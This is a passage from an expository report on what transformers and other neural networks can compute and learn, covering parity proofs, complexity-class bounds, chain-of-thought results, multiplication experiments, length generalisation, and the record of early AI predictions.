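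For soft attention, which takes weighted averages, Hahn proved a weaker result. If all scores lie between −A and A, no token can receive a weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1). With A = 1 and 1,001 tokens, that is about 0.007. The effect of changing one bit on the final vector therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Since changing one bit flips the parity, the outputs for odd and even strings move closer together as strings get longer, and the model's confidence in its answer falls towards 50%.

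A model can be right with low confidence, so Hahn's proof does not show that soft attention gets parity wrong. He explains that proofs about accuracy are hard to find because showing that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a question in complexity theory that has been open for decades.

### A transformer that computes parity

Three years later, *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gave the weights of a soft-attention transformer that computes parity for strings of every length. It has only two layers and uses vectors of nine numbers. Let k be the number of 1s in the string, with positions numbered from 0 and a special marker at position 0.

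1. A head in the first layer attends equally to all n positions, which gives the average k/n.
2. The feed-forward network then marks position k. At position i it computes max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1), divided by n. This is 1/n if i equals k and 0 otherwise.
3. In the second layer, one head attends more strongly to odd positions and another to even positions. The difference between them shows whether the marked position is odd.

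For the string 1011, the transformer counts three 1s, marks position 3 and finds that 3 is odd.

When n is even, the final score is 2·tanh(c)/n² for strings with an odd number of 1s and −2·tanh(c)/n² for strings with an even number, where the designer chooses the constant c. The transformer answers "odd" if the score is positive. With c = 1, it gives the correct answer a probability of about 50.4% when n is 10 and about 50.00004% when n is 1,000. Chiang and Cholak tested it on strings of up to 1,000 bits and found no errors.

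The construction is consistent with Hahn's result because, although always right, it is almost never confident. The loss of confidence depends on Hahn's assumption that every operation is smooth, meaning that a tiny change in its input cannot cause a much larger change in its output. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε). If ε is zero, it turns (s, −s) into (1, −1) for any positive s, however small. Chiang and Cholak used this to make the confidence as high as they liked. But software always sets ε slightly above zero. With ε = 0.00001, a score of 0.0000015 becomes only about 0.0005, and Hahn's result applies again.

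What a transformer can compute also depends on its numerical precision. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer that stores every number with the same number of bits, whatever the input length, can compute only functions in AC0. This is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or" and "not" gates. Parity has been known since the 1980s to be outside AC0.

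| Version of the transformer, one pass | Can it compute parity for every length? |
|---|---|
| Hard attention, any precision | No |
| Soft attention, fixed number of bits | No |
| Soft attention, exact arithmetic | Yes, with confidence close to 50% |
| Soft attention, exact arithmetic, layer normalisation with ε = 0 | Yes, with any confidence below 100% |

Whether a headline such as "transformers cannot compute parity" is true therefore depends on which row it refers to. Real models come closest to the second row, but the impossibility there is asymptotic, and Hahn did not regard his asymptotic results as conclusive evidence about practical systems. He suggests that language models did well despite these results because people also struggle with deeply nested sentences, such as "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", and so ordinary text contains few of them.

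### TC0 and what depends on a conjecture

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on everything a transformer can compute in one pass, not only parity. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the number of bits per value grows no faster than log n, where n is the length of the text. They chose this precision because it lets a value point to any position in the text. For example, 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 positions. Under these assumptions, every function the transformer computes is in TC0, the class that allows majority gates as well as the gates of AC0. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

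The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, piece by piece. A layer multiplies, adds, exponentiates and averages numbers with few bits, and circuits with majority gates can do each of these in a fixed number of stages, even when there are n numbers to average. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that one simple procedure can generate the circuits for all input lengths. Without such a condition, circuit families can "solve" problems that no computer program can, because someone could build the answers into the circuits.

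Parity is in TC0, so this theorem doesn't rule out computing it. For harder tasks, failure follows only if TC0 is strictly smaller than some class that contains it.

| Task | One pass fails on some inputs if |
|---|---|
| Tracking permutations of five objects, or evaluating a logical formula | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Solving systems of linear equations, or deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence (for a broad class of grammars) | TC0 ≠ P |
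| Finding out whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true | TC0 ≠ NP |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. TC0 is contained in NC1, NC1 in P, and P in NP. If TC0 were equal to P, it would also equal NC1, so the conjecture in each row is at least as likely as the one above it. Kolaitis and Sengupta confirm that nobody has yet proved even that TC0 and P differ. A forecaster can still be confident that they differ, because otherwise a computer with enough processors could solve every problem in P in a fixed number of rounds.

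Relaxing the precision premise does not help much. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves that the same limit holds at precision far beyond anything practical. The premise that the number of layers is fixed matters more, and the earlier results on connectedness show what even a logarithmic number of extra layers can achieve.

Merrill and Sabharwal also made a broader and openly speculative suggestion, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. Transformers are shallow because designers wanted to train them in parallel, so any architecture that is equally parallel will probably have similar limits. If so, the limit applies to much of the research programme, not only to transformers. But escaping it may require giving up only a little parallelism, since the linear recurrent networks with full matrices described earlier can track permutations and still run largely in parallel. Merrill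 and Sabharwal mention that the limit might help models learn by restricting what they can represent, but they had no evidence for this.

Their paper also states that a decoder violates their formal setup if it can read its own earlier output. This is the condition that matters most for current systems.

### Composing two functions

Some limits come from the width of a transformer's layers rather than its depth. Suppose a prompt lists the father and mother of each of n people, one fact per token, and then asks for the mother of Anna's father. Answering requires composing two functions, "father of" and "mother of". In 2024, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou used a communication argument to show that a single attention layer cannot do this once n is large enough.

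The argument relies on how attention sums over tokens. The query at the final position, which contains the question, does not depend on either list. Each head returns the sum of exp(score) × value over all tokens, divided by the sum of exp(score). What the tokens that list mothers add to these two sums does not depend on who anyone's father is. With H heads, m numbers per value and p bits per number, this contribution has H(m + 1)p bits.

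Now keep the list of mothers the same and change the list of fathers. Anna's father could be any of the n people, and the layer has to name his mother using the same H(m + 1)p bits every time. Those bits must therefore contain the whole list of mothers. If every person's mother could be any of n people, there are nⁿ possible lists, so

H(m + 1)p ≥ n log₂ n.

A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per value and 16-bit precision has 66,048 bits, which is enough for about 5,300 people. With more people than that, the layer must get some of these questions wrong. Unlike most results on TC0, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, and it gives a specific size at which failure begins.

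But the proof covers only one layer. With two layers, the question's position can look up Anna's father in the first layer and his mother in the second, so each lookup needs to carry only one name. Current models have many more layers. A one-layer model could also succeed by writing down the father's name and then looking up his mother in a second pass.

### What changes when the model writes steps

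Writing down intermediate results is called chain of thought. The model generates a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The number of layers stays the same, but each new token can depend on earlier ones, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the output.

Parity becomes easy because the model can write a running tally. For 1011, the tally starts at 0 and flips between 0 and 1 whenever the next bit is 1.

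| Token written | Tally so far | Next bit of 1011 | New tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| third | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fourth | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last tally is 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Each pass only has to XOR two bits, the latest tally and the next input bit. The latest tally is always at the end of the text, and position information lets the model find the next input bit.

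Kolaitis and Sengupta collect theorems that relate the number of intermediate tokens to the problems a transformer can solve. The theorems below are for an input of length n and precision proportional to log n.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | still only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to n | everything that takes linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time |
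| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | anything that a computer program can compute |

The survey credits the result about P to a 2024 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal on chain of thought. One direction is simple, since polynomially many passes through the network, each taking polynomial time, take polynomial time in total. For the other direction, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved.

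The transformer has no tape, so the difficult part is finding which symbol the machine is now reading. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's position, then looks for the last time the machine was there, which is a kind of search that attention is good at. Suppose the machine starts at square 0 and moves right, right and left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it is back at square 1. It was last there at its second step, so the symbol is whatever it wrote then.

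A logarithmic number of tokens adds nothing to the class because a circuit can try all the possible texts at once. For an input of length 1,024, for example, that could be ten tokens, and with two kinds of token there are 1,024 possible texts. The circuit can check them all, find the one the model would have written and use its answer. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input length, there are far too many texts for this.

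*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma, 2024) uses transformers to imitate circuits instead of Turing machines, so that each token in effect gives the output of one gate. The researchers also trained transformers with and without intermediate steps on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including combining permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating circuits. Writing the steps improved accuracy dramatically, especially for networks with few layers. That is much better evidence for a forecaster than a proof that suitable weights exist. But the researchers designed the steps and trained the models to write them, so the experiments don't show that a model would work out useful steps for itself.

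### How many steps, and under which premises

The theorems on chain of thought are as idealised as the limits they seem to remove. They show that suitable weights exist for each problem in P, but not that one trained model can solve every such problem. The equivalence with P also assumes a form of hard attention that averages over all positions tied for the highest score. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, researchers did not prove until 2026 that transformers with ordinary soft attention and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine.

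A task may also need an impractical number of tokens. The table above implies that any task outside TC0 needs more than a logarithmic number of tokens, and that any task that takes more than quadratic time needs more than a linear number. The survey also cites a 2025 paper by Bavandpour, Huang, Rofin and Hahn that derives the minimum number of steps for various algorithmic problems, but only for hard attention. When a task is possible with chain of thought, such bounds help forecasters estimate at least how many tokens or steps it would take.

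Real models also have a limited context window, the amount of text they can process at once. With a window of 256,000 tokens, a procedure that writes n² tokens for an input of n tokens fits only up to n = 505. The theorem about P assumes that the window is as long as the procedure needs.

Writing steps may achieve very little if other premises fail. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that use ordinary fixed-precision floating-point numbers and have no information about position. The encoder reads the input, and the decoder then generates tokens and reads them back. Even with this feedback, the model can only recognise properties that depend on how often each token occurs, counted up to some maximum. It can check that the input contains exactly five a's, but not that it contains more a's than b's. It can't check parity either, because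 no maximum count is enough.

The limit on counting comes from rounding. When a transformer adds many copies of the same small number at fixed precision, the sum eventually stops changing, as in the 16-bit counter that never gets past 2,048. The running tally doesn't help, because without position information the model cannot determine which bit comes next. Ahvonen and colleagues also proved that if such a model never stops writing, it eventually repeats a loop in which no token occurs twice.

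Current language models have position information, and most have no separate encoder, so this theorem does not cover them. It still shows that a forecaster who argues that chain of thought takes transformers beyond TC0 should check the assumptions behind that claim as carefully as those behind the limit.

### Whether anyone can check

Even a paper's title can give the wrong idea of what its proofs cover. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves its theorems for linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax step. It shows that linear attention cannot beat a simple linear formula at predicting series in which each value is a weighted sum of the last few values plus random noise. The formula is the best possible predictor for such data, so no other method could beat it either. The paper also proves a result specific to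 linear attention, that one layer does strictly worse than the formula, by a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the series length n grows. The experiments it cites, in which real transformers often lose to simple linear models, are better evidence about real transformers than the theorems are.

Small design choices can also decide which theorem applies. Some models combine global attention, in which a token can attend to all earlier tokens, with local attention, in which it can attend only to the last few. Engineers usually add local attention to save computation, but Li and Cotterell (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that adding it also increases expressive power when precision is fixed. Without position information, a model with only global attention can reliably recognise whether a string begins with a certain token,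 but not whether it ends with that token. A model with only local attention can recognise the ending but not the beginning, and a model with both kinds can recognise either. In their experiments, models with position information also did better with both kinds of attention than with global attention alone, including on ordinary text.

Leading laboratories do not publish the full designs of their models, so outsiders may not know the number of layers, the precision of each operation, the kinds of attention used, or whether the model runs some layers repeatedly on difficult inputs. This makes it hard to apply theorems that depend on these details, such as those about fixed precision, to a commercial system.

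The broader theorems are more useful because they depend on facts that are easier to observe. Users can usually tell whether a model writes intermediate text and whether it can run programs. If it does either, the limit on a single pass no longer applies to the whole answer. It still applies to each token, as does the operation count in Sikka and Sikka's argument. A model that has to answer immediately, for example because a product needs replies within a fraction of a second, is still subject to the single-pass limit.

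Knowing the full design would not settle how these formal results relate to the behaviour of trained models, which Kolaitis and Sengupta describe as a central challenge for the field.

The table below applies the results to a reasoning model (one that writes long intermediate text before it answers) that can use a tool to run programs. The entries assume a fairly standard design, which nobody outside the laboratory can confirm for most leading models.

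| Theorem | Main premises | Does a tool-using reasoning model meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Parity is impossible with hard attention (Hahn) | each head reads one position, fixed number of layers, one pass | No. It uses soft attention and many passes. |
| Confidence on parity falls towards 50% (Hahn) | soft attention, smooth operations, one pass | Roughly, if it has to answer at once. No, if it can keep a tally or run a program. |
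| Two layers can compute parity (Chiang and Cholak) | exact arithmetic, specially chosen weights | No. Its precision is limited and its weights come from training. |
| Everything computable lies in TC0 (Merrill and Sabharwal) | fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision, no reading of its own output | Probably for each token. Not for the whole answer. |
| One layer cannot compose functions on large lists (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou) | a single layer that is too narrow for the list | No. It has many layers. |
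| Polynomially many steps give exactly P (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) | averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision, unlimited context | Only in part. Its context is limited, though a program can do long computations outside it. |
| Generated text adds almost nothing (Ahvonen and colleagues) | fixed precision, no position information, separate encoder and decoder | No. It meets only the premise about precision. |

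## Does being able to express a function mean being able to learn it?

A model that can write intermediate steps or run a program avoids most of the limits on a single pass, but that only means that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them. For example, a two-layer transformer can multiply four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps if it has the right weights, but ordinary training almost never finds them.

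### Training three units is hard in the worst case

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the weights makes the network give the correct answer for every example in a given list. A fast method for deciding this in every case would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which most specialists think is impossible.

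The proof turns a puzzle that is known to be hard into a training set. The puzzle is to divide n people between two rooms so that no committee on a given list has all its members in the same room. Each person gets one input, and the examples are:

- all inputs 0, with the answer 1
- one person's input on and the rest off, with the answer 0 (one example per person)
- the inputs of exactly one committee's members on, with the answer 1 (one example per committee)

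Suppose the output unit computes "and", so the network outputs 1 only if both hidden units fire. Each person's own example must then switch off at least one hidden unit. Put everyone whose example switches off the first unit in room 1 and everyone else in room 2. The first unit fires when all inputs are 0, so its offset b is positive. Each person in room 1 has an example that switches this unit off, so each of their weights is at most −b. If all m members of a committee were in room 1, the unit's sum for that committee would be at most b − mb, which is not positive, so the unit would stay off and the network would get the committee's example wrong. The same argument applies to room 2, so any weights that fit the examples give a solution to the puzzle.

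In the other direction, a solution to the puzzle gives suitable weights. The first unit gets weight −1 for everyone in room 1, weight n for everyone in room 2 and an offset of 0.5, and the second unit gets the same values with the rooms swapped. Blum and Rivest added a few more inputs and examples to force the output unit to act as "and".

Without those additions, the training set would be easy to fit with an "or" at the output, because one hidden unit could fire when no input is on and the other when at least two are. Extra hidden units also make the problem easy, because with one unit for each example whose answer is 1, the listing recipe from the start of this report fits any consistent training set. The problem is therefore hard because it demands a perfect fit from a tiny network of fixed design. Practitioners usually train networks much larger than the smallest one that would work,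 accept some errors, and have data that nobody designed to encode a puzzle. Blum and Rivest concluded that it is important to choose a network and an input encoding that suit the problem.

Unless P equals NP, their theorem rules out a full replacement for Rosenblatt's guarantee, because no procedure can quickly find weights for this small network in every case where they exist. But a forecaster can infer very little from this about which practical tasks will be hard to learn.

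### Parity over a hidden subset

A more informative result concerns a task that gradient descent fails to learn from ordinary random data. The network is trained to predict the labels of random d-bit strings. Each label is the parity of the bits at a secret set of positions, which is the same for every string.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d units, which is wide enough to express parity over any subset of its d inputs. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d increased. At about 30 inputs, the network did no better than guessing.

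To see why, write each label as 1 or −1. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the average error. The part of it that depends on the hidden subset is a correlation, over all inputs, between the labels and the effect of that weight on the output. But the parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. No function can correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. If G² is the average squared effect of the weights on the output, the squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most G², so on average each is at most

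G² / 2^d.

For 30 inputs, the typical signal in the gradient is thus at most G/32,768, and for 100 inputs it is about G/10¹⁵. Training programs estimate the gradient from a sample of B examples, which adds noise of roughly G/√B. Detecting the signal with 30 inputs would take about a billion examples per step, roughly as many as there are possible combinations of input values.

The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help. Minsky and Papert's 1988 pessimism about gradient descent was justified for this kind of high-order problem. But the examples contain plenty of information, because each one is a linear equation about the hidden subset, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 30 inputs, forty random examples determine the subset uniquely more than 99.9% of the time, and the school method of eliminating unknowns then finds it almost instantly.

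The result does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses small samples, must fail (*Provable limitations of deep learning*, 2018). The gradients on individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct the subset, and carefully chosen starting weights might use this information. The difficulty also depends on the subset being unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of the whole string.

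Hidden parity is also an extreme case because being nearly right doesn't improve a learner's predictions. A learner that has identified 29 of the 30 chosen bits still predicts no better than chance. In most practical tasks, a partly correct rule makes somewhat better predictions, and gradient descent can improve it gradually.

### Adding the intermediate answers

If the final answer provides almost no signal, a trainer can supply answers to intermediate questions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this with small images of lines that slope up or down. The task was to give the parity of the slopes in a group of images. Training on the final answer alone made no progress for larger groups after 20,000 steps. Training that also used the slope of each image succeeded after only 2,500 steps.

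Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer. If the hidden subset contains 32 of 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. But the parity of 32 bits can be computed in 31 small steps, starting with 16 parities of two bits each, then combining those in pairs to get eight more, and so on. If the training data include the result of every step, the network can learn each step separately. For a first-level step, there are only 2,016 possible pairs of bits. The parity of the correct pair always matches the step's result, while the parity of any other pair matches it half the time, so the gradient clearly distinguishes the correct pair. With enough examples, one weight update is sufficient.

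In their experiments with 64 bits, it also mattered how the network practised the steps.

| Training method | Result for a hidden subset of 32 bits |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | no better than guessing |
| Intermediate answers, but each step builds on the network's own earlier results | steps improve, final answer stays at guessing |
| Intermediate answers, and each step starts from correct earlier results | learns the task |
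| The network's own earlier results, with a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones are informative | learns the task |

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can also train a one-layer transformer to find the parity of a whole string if the training data include written steps.

Preparing the intermediate answers for a hidden parity requires already knowing the subset. These results therefore show that training can teach a network a known procedure, but they don't show that a network will discover one. This distinction matters little for school arithmetic, because the steps are well known.

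### Multiplication in 2023

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. Long multiplication obtains digit k of the product from

s_k = the sum of a_i b_j over all pairs with i + j = k,
t_k = s_k + the carry from digit k − 1.

The last digit of t_k is digit k of the product, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, t₀ is 2 × 4 = 8. Then t₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1, and t₂ is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. The product is 408.

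In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the leading models of early 2023 on this task. ChatGPT correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%, and accuracy fell to near zero on larger numbers. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems, which multiplied numbers of up to four digits by numbers of up to two. It became almost perfect on the sizes in the training data but failed on larger ones, whether or not it wrote out its steps. Training it far past that point, at a cost of $50,000 for the version without steps, made no difference.

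They noted that transformers can express all the tasks they studied, so a lack of expressive power did not explain the failures. They suggested that the models match pieces of calculations from their training data instead of learning a general procedure. The partial calculations in problems that a model solved had appeared much more often in its training data than those in problems it got wrong, which supports this explanation. For one problem size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the written steps.

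Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors accumulate. If each step fails independently with probability ε, and the model does not recover from errors, it completes n steps correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps, this probability is 37% if ε = 1% and 99% if ε = 0.01%. The formula is correct but sets no lower limit on ε, so it could not predict how many more steps a model could reliably complete with better training.

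The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a stronger conclusion that October from a different paper, about a model called MathGLM. The largest version had two billion parameters and was trained on 50 million arithmetic problems. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5% for ChatGPT. In *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM* (2023), Marcus pointed out that any pocket calculator would score 100%, and that MathGLM's accuracy declined as the numbers grew. He inferred that language models generalise by similarity and never learn the multiplication algorithm. He thought hybrids might work, but wrote that language models on their own "remain stuck".

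### Training away the written steps

Seven months later, a much smaller model did well on much larger numbers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, to write out the steps of long multiplication. They then deleted the steps from the training data a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and continued training after each deletion. By the end, the model gave the answer without writing out any steps.

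| Model | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, writes steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps trained away | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, answers at once | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, writes steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

GPT-4 saw only five worked examples in its prompt, so comparing it with GPT-2 is unfair. But the first and third rows show the same network trained in different ways. Memorisation cannot explain the improvement, since there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers and the training set contained 808,000 problems. Marcus was therefore wrong that such models never learn a general procedure, at least for numbers of a given size. Deng and colleagues tested each model on numbers of the same size as those it had trained on, so their results don't refute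 the objection about larger numbers. With 11-digit numbers, the model could not absorb all the steps, but it was still right more than 70% of the time after absorbing some.

### Why ordinary training misses the solution

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer. When trained on four-digit multiplication problems with the intermediate steps gradually removed, it got every answer right. When trained only on questions and answers, it was right less than 1% of the time, as was a 12-layer network trained the same way.

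The successful network's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. The unsuccessful network quickly learned the answer's two rightmost digits and its leftmost one, and eventually the third from the right, but it never learned the other four. The rightmost digit depends on a single product, but the fourth from the right depends on ten of the 16 products because of carries. The researchers concluded that training had settled on a solution that leaves out most of the distant input digits needed for the middle of the answer, and that small changes to the weights could not improve it.

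To test this, they trained the network to predict t_k as well, without showing it any written steps. With this extra target and no change to the basic architecture, the network learned to multiply.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the format instead. If the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each part of the calculation involves only its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. In this account, the long distances exist only because people write numbers in a line. The two explanations are compatible, because a better layout also gives the network information about the procedure, much as the product x₁x₂ made XOR easy for a single threshold unit.

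The leading models of 2026 still have this weakness when they must answer immediately. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most exceed 90% on three-digit multiplication, but they cannot do five-digit multiplication. This is probably because developers have little reason to fix it. A model that can run a program only has to copy the numbers into it correctly. Bai and colleagues warn that some commercial models that appear to multiply well may be using a program in this way. Success with a tool counts if the forecast is about a product, but it is not evidence that the network has learned to multiply.

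### Functions that depend on every input

A theory that could predict such failures would be more useful than one that explains them afterwards. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) base their theory on sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. For 100 bits, parity always has a sensitivity of 100. Majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1, has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a single bit matters only when the count is close.

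"Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, meaning one whose output changes when almost any single bit is flipped, then slightly different weights will usually compute something else. Attention averages over all positions, so one bit among many has only a small effect. The network has to amplify that effect, which also amplifies any small error in its weights. The weights that work are therefore isolated, and gradient descent is unlikely to reach them. This explains why training rarely finds a transformer that computes parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) at every length, even though Chiang and Cholak built one by hand. It also explains why writing out intermediate steps helps, since each new tally depends on only two bits, the previous tally and the next input bit. In the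 experiments, networks trained on parity became more easily disrupted by small weight changes as the strings grew longer, but not when they wrote out steps.

Bai and colleagues' network learned its digits in an order that fits this theory. The leftmost digit of a product depends mostly on the leading digits of the factors, and the rightmost depends only on the last digit of each factor, while the middle digits can change when almost any digit of either factor changes. But the theorem is about long strings of bits, so the parallel is only suggestive.

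### Longer inputs than in training

Length generalisation, or success on inputs longer than any in the training data, is a demanding test of whether a network has learned a procedure. GPT-3 failed this test in 2023.

Hattie Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer will tend to generalise to longer inputs if one short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can easily learn to do. A short RASP-L program can copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice by finding the symbol it has just written in the original and writing the one after it. If symbols repeat, several places match and the program fails. In line with the conjecture, transformers trained on short strings could copy longer ones only if no symbol repeated.

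According to the paper, the conjecture accounts for most known cases of success and failure on such tasks. The researchers also used it to improve results on addition and parity, which have no obvious short program in their usual form. Both tasks become much easier if the text marks positions or includes suitable steps, and models trained on such text generalised much better. One weakness of the conjecture is that it sets no precise limit on what counts as "short". Failing to find a short program also doesn't prove that none exists, so predictions of failure depend partly on how good someone is at finding one.

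Huang and colleagues, including Hahn and Hattie Zhou, made the idea more precise in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). They used a language called C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and then add or compare the counts. A C-RASP program can compute majority by comparing the number of 1s with the number of 0s, but it provably can't compute parity, because it can't tell whether a count is odd. They proved that an idealised learner, which prefers simple weights among those that fit the data, will generalise to all lengths on a broad family of tasks that C-RASP can express.

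They then trained real transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on up to 150. The tasks included majority, sorting, copying, addition, parity and various simple formal languages. As predicted, the transformers mostly succeeded on tasks for which a C-RASP program exists and failed on the others. This is the best record of any theory discussed here, but it is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. Researchers already knew the outcome for several of the tasks, such as parity. The models were also small and trained from scratch on one task each, and the proof concerns an idealised learner, not gradient descent.

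*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that Mamba models with access to a software tool could add 1,000-digit numbers perfectly after training on step-by-step solutions for five-digit additions. Models trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by a one- or two-digit number also remained accurate at up to 1,000 digits. GPT-3's failure on larger problems therefore does not extend to all networks that produce text one token at a time.

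### When expressive power predicts what training achieves

A proof of impossibility reliably predicts failure if the trained system meets its premises, as the positive-factor versions of Mamba did when they scored zero on parity. A proof of possibility or membership in a large complexity class is much less useful for prediction. Transformers readily learn majority and sorting but struggle with parity and multiplication, although all four are in TC0. The theories that did better also describe what a model can express, but they count only simple solutions that work the same way at every length and survive small changes to the weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention that researchers can limit the size of the weights to exclude pathological constructions, but they don't address that question in their survey. A forecaster who reads that transformers "can" compute something should therefore check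 whether the construction depends on exact arithmetic or enormous weights.

Failures of training are also easier to fix than failures of expression. Changing only the training data took Bai and colleagues' two-layer network from less than 1% to 100%, whereas no training data would have enabled the Mark 1 perceptron to compute parity over its whole grid. If a system fails at something its model class can express, that is mainly evidence against how it is currently trained. How long the failure lasts depends on whether anyone has a reason to try to fix it and either knows the intermediate steps or can find a better format.

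## How past predictions about AI turned out

Forecasters have to use judgement to predict whether and how soon someone will find a missing method, because proofs and training experiments don't show this. People have been making such judgements about AI since the 1950s, and both optimists and sceptics have been badly wrong. Few of their predictions were based on a limit theorem, so the record is better evidence about expert judgement in general than about limits.

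### Extrapolating from early success

The best-known early predictions came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that they presented the predictions at a meeting in 1957 and published them in 1958. They reasoned from what computers could already do. Their examples, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), included designing small electric motors, playing checkers fairly well and composing music. The table adds some later predictions of the same kind. Rosenblatt's claims for the perceptron also belong in this group.

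| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Failed; clear successes came decades later |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | a computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No clear success by then |
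| Simon and Newell, 1957 | most theories in psychology will be programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Failed |
| Herbert Gelernter, 1960 | machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Failed |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965 | machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Failed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | machines will design better machines and take over the hardest scientific problems | 1978 | Failed |
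| Minsky, 1967 | "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | "within a generation", so by about 1997 | Failed |

Chess shows why the predictions were too optimistic. In 1958 Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough to fulfil the predictions about mathematics and music, and they cited their experience with chess and logic. Dreyfus's 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that their chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, so looking one move further ahead for each side means examining about 900 times as many positions. Reaching a beginner's level was therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to reach a champion's. The chess prediction came true after 40 years instead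 of ten.

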